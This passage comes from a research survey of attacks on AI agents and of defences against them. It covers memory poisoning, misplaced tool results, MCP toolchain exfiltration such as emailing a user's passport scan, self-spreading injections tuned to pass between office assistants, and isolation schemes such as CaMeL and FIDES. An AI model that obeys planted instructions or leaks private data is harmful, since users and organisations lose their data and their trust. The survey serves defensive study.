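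Nanobot's prompt also presented saved preferences as standing instructions to apply without confirmation, and the timer's message instructed the agent to carry out each scheduled job exactly as written. A model that obeyed a planted entry was therefore following Nanobot's instructions. When the researchers gave three of the models explicit permission to edit or delete suspicious entries, none of them did so in any follow-up round.

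For the memory attacks, Xu and colleagues also varied the later request. GLM-5 and Qwen3 together had saved 34 attacks. Of these, 20 worked when the user repeated the original request, and 20 worked when the user rephrased it. None worked when the user asked for a different action in the same field or for something unrelated. The planted notes were rules for a particular action, such as where to send the payment for an order, so they had no effect unless the user requested that action again.

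The coffee-shop case shows that an attack can carry over to an unrelated request, but there the planted text told the agent to complete an old request before starting any new one. Which tasks an attack can affect therefore depends partly on what the attacker writes. A broad instruction can interrupt any task, though the user may notice an odd question about a code repository. A narrow instruction takes effect only during a task it fits, so it looks like part of that task.

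### One sentence through storage, summary and reuse

Agents often condense what they have read before saving it. Suppose the hotel's newsletter contains the false sentence "The Lisbon conference now requires all speakers to book through our hotel." It might change as follows:

| Stage | Text | What the model can tell about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The full sentence, inside an email | A hotel sent it, and the hotel benefits from it |
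| Storage | The same sentence in the saved conversation | The email's sender and date, if the host keeps them |
| Summary | "Speakers must book through the conference hotel." | Nothing |
| Reuse | The summary, loaded when a colleague asks for help with next year's trip | It came from the agent's own memory |

The final version contains no command or suspicious address, and it is more persuasive than the original because it presents a hotel's claim about itself as a rule of the conference. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes made the claim sound more certain than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes.

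*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect with hostile language, which is easier to score than false claims. Agents wrote replies in simulated discussion threads. Each thread had two versions with the same set-up, except that the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. The later agents were not instructed to be hostile. After each message, a model updated a summary of under 80 words.

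The summaries could turn an insult into a mild description. The researchers give the example "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". An automatic classifier rated every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a warning, and all the summaries scored below it. To find out whether they still had an influence, Wang and colleagues calculated

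SPG(*τ*) = E[tox(*v*ₜ₊₁) | tox(*M*ₜ) < *τ*, hostile start] − E[tox(*v*ₜ₊₁) | tox(*M*ₜ) < *τ*, constructive start]

Here *M*ₜ is the current summary, *v*ₜ₊₁ is the next message, tox is the classifier's score, *τ* is the threshold and E is the average. The sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG) is the extra toxicity of replies that follow a summary the classifier passed as safe. With GPT-4o mini and 200 pairs of threads, the average score was 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one, a gap of 0.140.

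The summary didn't cause all of this, because each agent also read the message it was answering. When the agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, which is better evidence that the influence survived the summarising. With Llama 3.1 8B, when agents could also see earlier messages, the gap was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model, and both models are small and old.

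Wang and colleagues conclude that software should clean text before summarising it. Rewriting finished summaries that the classifier flagged left a gap of 0.086, whereas cleaning each hostile message before storage reduced it to less than 0.001. But cleaning the messages also removed the insults from the thread, where the next agent would have read them directly. A third method, which kept hostile messages out of the summary but not out of the thread, still left a gap of 0.103. Some of the benefit of early cleaning may therefore come from the cleaner thread.

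The experiment also tested hostility rather than a planted instruction or a false claim, so it supports the mechanism in the hotel example but does not measure it. An information-flow label would still mark the hotel summary as untrusted, because the label depends on the source of the content, not its wording.

Deleting the original entry may not undo its influence. Lin and colleagues report a study in which an agent repeatedly created new skills from its experience with old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them restored more of it, but not all.

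### A genuine result in the wrong task

*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that works without planted text or distorted summaries, using only true information. For example, an agent looks up order 1837 in one task, and the host stores the result. In a separate task, a user asks to cancel order 2941, but the host delivers the stored result for order 1837, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

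An attacker could cause this by interfering with a cache, a message queue or the system that restores interrupted work, and a software fault could do the same. Zhi and colleagues cite a flaw in the official MCP developer kit for TypeScript, CVE-2026-25536, that could send a correct response to the wrong client. They also cite a user's report that data from one conversation got into another in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Both examples show that results can end up in the wrong place, but they don't show how often this happens.

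Authenticity checks don't catch this. In the experiment, the software compared a fingerprint of each stored result with the original before delivering it, and the result passed because nobody had changed it. A digital signature of the kind the NSA recommends would pass too, since the right server had produced the message. Neither check establishes which request the message answers, whether the agent has already acted on it, or whether the facts have changed since. The researchers write this as a function 𝓑(*r*, *C*), which is 1 if result *r* is valid in context *C* and 0 otherwise. For a result *r* from task *A*,

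𝓑(*r*, *C*_A) = 1 but 𝓑(*r*, *C*_B) = 0

where *C*_A and *C*_B are the contexts of the two tasks. The result is identical in both lines of reasoning, so no inspection of the result alone can reveal the error.

Zhi and colleagues tested eight models in three frameworks and seven settings, with ten trials of each combination. On average, 64.9% of trials ended with a wrong change in the simulated system. The rate was 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 87.6% for GPT-5.5, 21.9% for Qwen3.8-Max and 1.9% for Claude Opus 5. The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation and the framework for less than 1%. The 98.9% rate that the paper gives for the full benchmark covers only GPT-5.5 in one framework.

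Resistance to prompt injection didn't predict these results. In two settings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted on the misplaced result every time. When the same result also contained an explicit instruction to ignore the user's task, the model refused every time, because the instruction was recognisable as an attack.

Some misplaced results concern the right object but are no longer valid, such as an approval that someone has since withdrawn or that the agent has already used. In a file-sharing test, 21 or 22 of the 24 combinations of model and framework failed every trial for each kind of invalid approval. Qwen3.8-Max, which had never shared the wrong file in that setting, shared the right file on an invalid approval every time. Telling GPT-5.5 plainly that the earlier authorisation had been revoked reduced its error rate from 100% to 20%.

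The task's wording contributed to the errors. In the prompt shown in the paper, the user asks the agent to check attachment B, but allows it to act on an object the session already shows as approved if the check is still running. An agent that sent attachment A after reading A's approval had arguably followed the user's instructions. The error rates might be lower if the user simply asked for attachment B.

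Software can make the missing checks without relying on the model. Zhi and colleagues gave each tool call an identifier and delivered only the result that matched the pending call. They also tested two other methods, in which each result came with either a ticket that allowed one action or a version number that became invalid when the object changed. With GPT-5.5, all three methods eliminated the wrong changes and still let the agent complete a legitimate action afterwards. Checking only the object's identity stopped the agent from sharing the wrong file but not from repeating an action on the right one.

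### How much of the sequence each experiment tests

| Study | How the material gets into storage | What happens next | What the researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The agent saves it, or it stays in the conversation | A request written to activate it | The harmful tool call |
| Xu and colleagues | The agent saves it | A timer, or a request like the first | Saving and harmful action, separately |
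| Wang and colleagues | Software summarises every message | The next reply in the same thread | The reply's toxicity |
| Zhi and colleagues | Test software stores a result and delivers it to the wrong task | A request that may permit using an approved object | A wrong change in the simulated system |

Li and colleagues provide the best comparison of storage types because they tested the same models against the same kinds of attack in each. CarryoverBench is more useful for deciding where a defence should act. Its results suggest that refusing to save untrusted instructions matters most, at least for hosts that tell the model to obey whatever it has saved. *TRAP* tests only the last stage, so its 64.9% is the error rate after a result has gone to the wrong task.

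None of the four measures how often the whole sequence would happen in ordinary use. For a planted note, that would require two more probabilities:

Pr(harm) = Pr(encounter) × Pr(plant | encounter) × Pr(suitable task | plant) × Pr(trigger | suitable task)

The benchmarks set the first and third terms to 1 by showing every agent the planted text and then giving it a task chosen to activate that text. Both terms would be lower in ordinary use, but the third rises as the agent handles more requests. If one request in ten could activate the planted text, and requests are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the next 20 could do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

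## Surveys of public tools and tests of how far an attack can spread

Planted text can make an agent do only what its tools allow. To steal data, an attacker needs the agent to have a tool that brings in outside text, a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out. These match the three conditions Willison identified in the GitHub theft, and tools that aren't malicious can meet all of them.

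Suppose the travel assistant can search the web, open files on the user's computer and send email. The user asks about hotels in Lisbon, and one of the pages the assistant finds contains instructions for AI assistants to email the user's passport scan to the page's author. The assistant opens the scan and sends it. All three tools work as intended, and none has a malicious description like those in the tool-poisoning experiments.

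Zhao and colleagues call this a parasitic toolchain attack. They surveyed public MCP servers to find out how common the necessary tools are, then tested whether complete combinations of those tools leak data.

### A census of public servers

The researchers collected 1,360 servers from two online catalogues and a community list, choosing only those that a user can install and start with one command. The servers offered 12,230 tools, which the researchers narrowed down in two stages:

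1. A language model read the tools' descriptions and input lists and flagged those that seemed able to fill one of the three roles. Three people reviewed its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.
2. An automated program had the code editor Cursor run the flagged tools. Where possible, the researchers supplied fake secrets and web pages they controlled, so they could see whether a tool really read or sent them. After another round of model analysis and human review, they confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total.

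The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, which is 27.2% of the sample.

Some of the other 4,604 flagged tools presumably couldn't do what their descriptions suggested, but others may not have run. About 30% of the servers required access tokens for outside services that were hard to sign up for. Others needed a database or a desktop program, and several didn't work even when set up correctly. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many tools failed for each reason, so the number with a usable capability may be well above 1,062.

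A confirmed tool has a usable capability, but not necessarily a defect. An email tool is on the list because it sends email, and removing that ability would make it useless. Other surveys look for faulty code instead. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes an automated scan of open-source servers for vulnerabilities, followed by a manual check of the candidates. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports that 1,317 of 10,655 servers (12.4%) risk leaking private data, for example through detailed logs or temporary files. The 27.2% from the toolchain study is not comparable to that 12.4%, and it would be wrong to call the 370 servers vulnerable.

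Only 19 of the 1,062 confirmed tools fill more than one role, and two of those fill all three. One of the two can run any command on the user's computer, so it can download a page, read a file or upload one. Only two servers cover every role, so an organisation that reviewed servers one at a time would almost never find all three roles together, just as the company in the agencies' procurement scenario saw only a low-risk tool.

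### The chance that ten servers cover all three roles

Many users connect several servers, so it matters how often a group of servers covers all three roles. Zhao and colleagues don't calculate this. The rough estimate that follows uses their counts of 128 servers that bring in outside text, 155 that read private data and 96 that send data out.

If a user picks ten of the 1,360 servers at random and *k* of the 1,360 have a certain capability, the chance that none of the ten has it is about (1 − *k*/1360)¹⁰. For example, 128 servers can bring in text, so the chance of picking none of them is about (1 − 128/1360)¹⁰, or 0.372. The table gives the same calculation for every combination of roles.

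| Missing from all ten servers | Servers that have at least one of these roles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in text | 128 | 0.372 |
| Reading private data | 155 | 0.298 |
| Sending data out | 96 | 0.481 |
| Bringing in text and reading private data | 279 | 0.101 |
| Bringing in text and sending data out | 220 | 0.171 |
| Reading private data and sending data out | 246 | 0.136 |
| All three | 370 | 0.042 |

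Subtracting the first three probabilities from 1 removes the groups that lack a role. But it removes a group twice if the group lacks two roles, so the next three probabilities have to go back in. The last one corrects for groups that lack all three:

1 − (0.372 + 0.298 + 0.481) + (0.101 + 0.171 + 0.136) − 0.042 = 0.215

About one in five random groups of servers would have everything the attack needs. The chance rises with the number of servers, from about 5% for five to about 60% for twenty. The published overlaps between roles add up to 368 servers instead of 370, but this discrepancy changes the result by about a tenth of a percentage point.

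Real users choose servers for their work and favour popular ones, whereas a random draw gives an obscure hobby project the same weight as a widely used server. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, matched 3,854 servers to download records and found that 90% of downloads were of servers for software development and other IT work. Servers published by registered companies accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

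For a programmer, the true chance may be higher than one in five. General-purpose servers, such as those that control a web browser, grew to about half of downloads by early 2026. A browser can both open a stranger's page and type private data into a form. In the census, development and testing servers were the most likely to read private data (29.1% of them), and communication and email servers were the most likely to send data out (37.0%). Someone who connects a browser, a folder of code and a team chat may have a complete set with only those three. The estimate also leaves out the built-in tools that some hosts have for managing files or running commands. But a user whose ten servers all search public databases will never have a complete set.

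*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a better estimate. It catalogues 78,302 candidate server projects as of June 2026 and 9,200 entries from configuration files that list the servers a project uses. The files record which servers developers combine, but the researchers leave the analysis of those combinations to others. Even that analysis would show only which servers people had configured, not which ones their agents used.

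### How often complete chains worked

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether complete sets of tools would leak data. They chose ten popular tools for each role and joined them into ten chains. Nine chains randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from one Microsoft 365 server.

The researchers put instructions for AI agents where the first tool in each chain would find them, such as on a web page. They gave Cursor a routine request to fetch that content and checked whether private data was sent to the intended recipient. Cursor ran all tool calls without asking for approval. They tried each chain ten times.

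| What the chain connected | Successful trials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Web page, local file, Gmail | 8 |
| Web page, program settings, Notion | 7 |
| Web page, Excel file, Feishu document | 6 |
| Web page, Slack history, email campaign | 4 |
| Three tools within Microsoft 365 | 3 |
| Gmail, record of recent tool calls, a new issue | 3 |
| Web page, environment settings, Slack | 2 |
| Web page, Linear projects, Monday.com item | 2 |
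| Web page, database, Linear issue | 1 |
| Web page, Monday.com board, music collection | 0 |

The researchers emphasise that nine of the ten chains succeeded at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The first figure counts a chain that worked in one trial out of ten the same as one that worked in eight. This makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the danger of a single encounter. The planted text entered the context in every trial, so the other 64 trials failed at a later point.

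The researchers suggest that an attack works better when its tools fit together naturally. In the chain that always failed, the agent would have had to hide a work plan in the name of a records folder. This explanation is plausible, but ten chains are too few to test it because the chains differed in several ways.

These rates apply to agents that act without approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) reports that this set-up is common. Of the 1,723 host applications it found on GitHub, only 37.2% ask for approval before running a tool. That figure counts every application equally, however many people use it. Zhao and colleagues also cite usage statistics from Anthropic, in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users turn on full automatic approval. A person who reads the approval prompts might well refuse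 to email a settings file to a stranger, but the trials don't measure how often.

### The same tools with different models

In another test, the researchers kept the tools the same and changed the model. They tried the chain from a web page to a local file to Gmail in five hosts, with three versions of the planted text. One version was forceful, one was polite and one was encoded to disguise it. They ran each combination five times, again with automatic execution. The table shows the combined results for each model.

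| Model | Released | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | – | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 12 of 75 (16%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | 11 of 75 (15%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0 of 75 |

As of December 2026, all the named models are more than a year old, and their makers have since released newer ones. The table shows how much models of one period differed, but it provides little information about the agents people use now.

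The attack had no successes in 75 trials for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but if the trials were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. The three texts were also fixed, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts the wording. On the two most vulnerable models, the attack succeeded in 38 of 45 trials with the forceful text and 22 of 45 with the encoded one, so disguising the instructions didn't help the attacker in these tests.

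Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model behaves similarly in different hosts, but GPT-4.1 is an exception. With GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 9 of 15 trials in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in only 3 of 60 across the other four hosts. The study doesn't establish what Codex did differently.

### Whether the design alone is to blame

Zhao and colleagues argue that the root cause of the attack is MCP's design, not inherently unsafe models. They say MCP neither keeps outside text from influencing later tool calls nor limits those calls to what a task needs. Their own cross-model test makes this hard to accept as the whole explanation. The agents had the same tools and read the same planted text, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 75% across them. A weakness they all shared can't account for that difference, and Zhao and colleagues conclude from the test that success depends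 primarily on the model's reasoning and safety training.

The design still determines what is possible, since an agent with no way to send data out can't email the passport scan, whichever model it uses. If the agent has all three kinds of tool, the outcome depends on how the model reacts to the planted text. A company can make theft less likely by choosing a resistant model, but it has to check resistance again whenever it changes models.

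In experiments without an attacker, more of the risk comes from the design itself. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on routine office and programming tasks with eight honest servers. The files and databases that the agents read contained fake passwords and access keys. In many of the tasks, the user wanted only a summary, report or script, which didn't need to include the secrets. The agents still carried secrets across a trust boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of the runs of these tasks, depending on the model.

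The route the data took mattered more than the model. In simple statistical comparisons, the type of route accounted for 62.2% of the variation in the failure rate and the model for 32.0%. With GPT-5.4 alone, the failure rate ranged from 0% on some routes to 74.4% on others, and it was highest when the agent copied data from a browser. The researchers also counted cases where a secret moved from one file to another on the same computer, so many of these failures exposed nothing to outsiders.

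The two studies may disagree about how much the model matters because they test different abilities. To resist an attack, a model has to recognise a suspicious instruction, and some models are much better at this than others. An honest task contains no such instruction, so the model has to notice without any warning that a deployment script shouldn't include a live password.

### How planted text spreads through shared files

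The toolchain attack affects one user's agent, but agents also write files that other people's agents read. Suppose Ana's travel assistant reads a conference guide containing planted text and saves that text as a note. The next week Ana asks for a trip report, and the assistant copies the planted text into it. Ana sends the report to Ben, whose assistant reads it, saves the same text, and may copy it into Ben's next document.

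Ana and Ben have separate assistants with separate memories, and the assistants never exchange messages. Dividing memory by user prevented leaks in the experiments with pooled notes, but it doesn't help here because Ana shares the file on purpose.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests how far such text can spread. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people in settings such as customer support, healthcare administration and planning a party. Each person had an assistant that ran in OpenClaw and had its own files and memory. The assistant acted only when its user asked it to read, write or edit something. At the start, one file in each group contained the attack.

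Copies of the planted text would normally degrade as assistants summarised or shortened them. In the main version of the attack, the text also leads each assistant to send its new documents through an outside service run by the attacker. The service restores a complete copy of the attack in the documents before returning them, and it can keep whatever it receives. Of the affected assistants, 96–100% sent it at least one file.

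The table shows how far the attack spread. An assistant counts as affected if it saved the attacker's goal, which could range from a false preference for a soft drink brand to an instruction to run harmful software. A chain of two means the attack passed from the first affected assistant to a second.

| Model | Assistants affected | Runs with at least one affected | Chain of two or more | Chain of four or more |
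|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

Spread depended on how often an assistant opened an affected file and what it did afterwards. After reading one, an unaffected assistant adopted the goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read contained the goal, partly because affected assistants often left it out of new documents. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 left it out most often.

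The researchers also ran three larger simulations, each with 30 people and three poisoned files. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The longest chains of transmission included eight assistants. The most active fifth of assistants caused 69% of the transmissions, while 53% of those affected never passed the attack on.

Files kept spreading the attack after their authors had moved on. In one run, a single document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. In another, the first assistant to read a poisoned file resisted it, but three others that read it later adopted the attack's goal. Clearing one assistant's memory would not end the attack, because reading another affected file could bring it back.

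### What the simulated rates depend on

The rates describe attacks that the researchers had already made effective. For each model in the table, an AI agent revised the attack's wording until it passed from one assistant to another in more than half of simulated practice runs. This took 109 runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The table leaves out a fifth model, Grok 4.6. The researchers stopped testing it after 571 runs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs. The table shows how far an attack might spread once someone has found wording that works, but it omits most of the difference between models in how hard that wording was to find.

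All the assistants in a simulation used the same model, and the attack's wording was specific to that model. In a real office, Ana and Ben might use different models, and text that works on Ana's assistant might fail on Ben's. The researchers also made sure that files could eventually carry the attack to every person in the simulated groups, whereas in real organisations many files go to one reader or none. The share of assistants affected in a simulation is therefore a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

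The attacker's goal also made some difference. Most of the goals were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the tests used only goals that would damage security, such as weakening a firewall, the share of affected assistants fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The main version fails if the host blocks connections to the attacker's service. OpenClaw allows connections to public websites by default, but a company could restrict them to an approved list. The researchers tested a version without the service on one other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It affected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second in 30% and a third in 12%. These rates are lower than those in the table, but the lack of the service may not explain the whole gap, because the model was different and the search for effective wording was shorter. Most failures to spread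 occurred when an affected assistant wrote a document without the planted text, which happened with 32% of documents at the first step of a chain and about 65% at the next two.

Evidence from outside simulations is limited. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says OpenAI has reported that, while it was training its models against attacks, injections emerged that copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, but it saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls. The paper also cites a count of 506 posts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that contained instructions aimed at AI readers. People or their agents therefore do plant such text in public, but the count doesn't show whether any agent obeyed it or passed it on.

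## Tests of isolation and other defences

In the office simulations, planted text spread because each assistant read a colleague's file in the same context as its user's requests and its own tools. A defence can give each tool or agent its own context, keep outside text away from the model that plans the work, hold back memories that the current audience shouldn't see, or restrict which tools the agent loads.

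### A separate context for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gave every third-party app its own model, memory and process. A central program called the hub receives the user's request, works out which apps are needed, and passes each one only the relevant data, with the user's permission. Apps can't contact each other directly. If the email app needs a file from the cloud drive, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the hub relays it after the user approves. The components that relay messages contain no language model, so a persuasive message has no effect on them.

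The hub also makes its own plan from the user's request before any app runs. If an app later asks for something outside that plan, the permission dialog includes a warning.

The researchers ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on an ordinary system in which all apps shared a context, both using GPT-4. On the ordinary system, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, an attack could succeed only if the user approved a request. An approval dialog, always with a warning, appeared in 7.6% of the attacks, so at most 7.6% could succeed. If users approved one in ten of those dialogs, fewer than 1% of the attacks would succeed.

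Isolation also prevented an accidental data leak. In the shared system, a user told a medical app about heart surgery, and the model later passed this to a flight-booking app that had asked for "personal" information. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. When the user refused, the flight app received no details, and the user had to type in the ones it needed.

Otherwise, isolation had little effect on performance. Both systems gave correct answers to 95% of the requests that required apps to work together, and IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of requests. But Wu and colleagues don't try to stop attacks within a single app. A malicious email can still take over the email app, and then only the consent prompt for irreversible actions can stop the attacker from sending a message.

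### One model call for two robots

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested separation between agents that work as a team. In a simulated kitchen, two robots, Alice and Bob, had to put food in a fridge. Normally, a single call to GPT-4o-mini takes both robots' observations and returns an action for each. They planted a notice in the observations claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that someone had to break them. They then repeated the test with a separate call for each robot. The table shows how often Bob acted on the notice.

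| Robots whose observations contained the notice | One shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alice only | 3 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Both | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |

Separate calls stopped the notice from spreading to Bob but did not protect a robot that read it directly. Alice's harmful actions rose from an average of 0.8 per run to 4.4, because Bob had been assigned most of the breaking in the shared call.

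Five runs per condition is very few. If the design made no difference, all three affected runs in the top row would still fall in the shared group about one time in 12. Other runs make chance a less likely explanation. In an earlier batch with a shared call, Bob acted on Alice's notice in all five runs, and in a three-robot version with separate calls, neither of the other robots acted on it in any of the five runs. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the percentages could change a lot with more runs or a newer model.

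The robots still shared a memory, and the researchers exploited this by rewording the notice so that breaking the egg seemed to protect the food Bob was carrying. This claim entered the shared memory in all five runs, appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four, and led Bob to break the egg in one. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest giving each robot its own memory, but they didn't test this, and it would stop the robots from sharing what they learn about the kitchen.

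### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates decisions from outside text within a single agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

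For the Lisbon trip, the program might be:

```
mail = search_mailbox("Lisbon conference registration")
dates = ask_quarantined_model("Find the conference dates", mail, DateRange)
fares = search_fares("Lisbon", dates)
flight = cheapest(fares)
if flight.price < 400:
    book_flight(flight)
```

1. The privileged model writes this program before anyone has opened the mailbox, so the hotel newsletter can't influence it.
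2. The interpreter searches the mailbox and stores the results, including the newsletter, under the name `mail`. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the mail and returns two dates. The newsletter's hidden request may affect which dates it returns, but the answer has no room for anything else.
4. The interpreter records where the dates came from and who may read them. The fares and the chosen flight inherit these labels.
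5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.
6. If the policy allows it, the interpreter books the flight.

The newsletter can't add two hotel nights because the program has no hotel booking step. The newsletter could still cause a booking for the wrong week. A policy that accepts dates only from the conference organiser's address would prevent that, but then the assistant couldn't use dates from a colleague's email.

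CaMeL gives less protection against a malicious tool. The privileged model has to read the tool descriptions to write the program, and the design treats them as trusted. A poisoned description could therefore change the program. A tool added partway through the task can't enter a program already written, but the privileged model may read its description when planning for the next request.

According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a fundamental limitation of the two-model pattern is that it can't handle tasks whose steps are in untrusted data, such as a request to do whatever an email asks.

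### CaMeL in later tests

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and plants attacks in the data the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the CaMeL defence stopped nearly all of these attacks in its original tests while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests support the security result but show a larger drop in task completion.

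*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with a coordinator to assign their work. It ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
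| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the attacks in the middle column succeeded because untrusted data became a trusted instruction as it passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration of this, the researchers asked a coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database survived the summarising, and the coordinator included the summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. Although each agent followed CaMeL's rules, the notification agent's privileged model treated the whole message as its user's request and added an email to an outside address.

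In the version in the last column, each message has an instruction part and a data part. The interpreter rejects the instruction part if it includes anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read the data part. None of these tests used policies, so the results cover attacks on the plan but not attempts to corrupt the data passing through it.

On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Protecting the messages between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL reduces completion partly because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add the full output format to each tool's description, and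 many public tools lack this information.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, with similar results. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

In *INFUSE* (2026), a "CaMeL-style" defence barely changed the attack success rate. That defence only filtered commands, using a policy based on the user's request, and lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The test therefore provides little evidence about CaMeL itself or against the results above, but it is a useful warning to developers who plan to copy one part of the design.

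The interpreter's labels also miss some leaks, including a kind that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a note to "free" and changes it to "busy" only if a private calendar contains a medical appointment. If there is no appointment, the change never runs, so the note gets no private label even though "free" reveals that there is no appointment.

CaMeL also checks each policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so an assistant could pay for a hotel and then find that the policy forbids the flight. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, which can also enforce rules about order, such as getting approval before a payment. This check is kept manageable by considering more paths through a loop than the program would take, so it may reject some safe plans.

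### Hiding only the untrusted results

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) is designed to apply information-flow labels with less loss of flexibility. It keeps the normal loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. When part of a tool's result would make the context less trusted, the host stores that part and shows the model only a name for it, leaving the rest visible. If the travel assistant searches the mailbox, the model might see that an email arrived on 3 May, with `#email_0.body` in place of its text. The model can pass that name to another tool or ask a quarantined model a question about the contents.

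The model can also open and read a stored item. The whole context then counts as untrusted, and a policy blocks later actions that require trust.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks. Hiding the untrusted results reduced that to 21, and adding the policies reduced it to none. All 21 depended on the model opening a stored item and acting on it, so hiding text isn't enough if the model can open it at any time.

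The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed, without attacks.

| Set-up | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Policies, but nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. Policies alone would have reduced it to 42%, so hiding results recovered some of the loss, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most actions and the model struggled with stored items. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures were on tasks that the policies are meant to block. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

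FIDES doesn't ensure that the agent decides well. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The host had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the model judged by the amounts, found a large one and changed the password. No untrusted text had influenced the decision, and the policies allowed it. Planted instructions can also spoil a summary, because the quarantined model still reads them.

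### Checking the audience before memory enters the context

Dividing memory by user prevented leaks in the pooled-memory experiments, but one user can belong to several groups. Suppose Ana privately tells the travel assistant's owner that she is changing jobs, and the assistant saves this. It should be able to recall this when Ana and the owner talk again, but not in a group chat that includes Ben. Labelling the memory with Ana's name doesn't distinguish the private conversation from the group chat.

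Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes labelling each item with everyone who was present when the assistant recorded it. The host may add item *F* to the context of conversation *C* only if

*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*)

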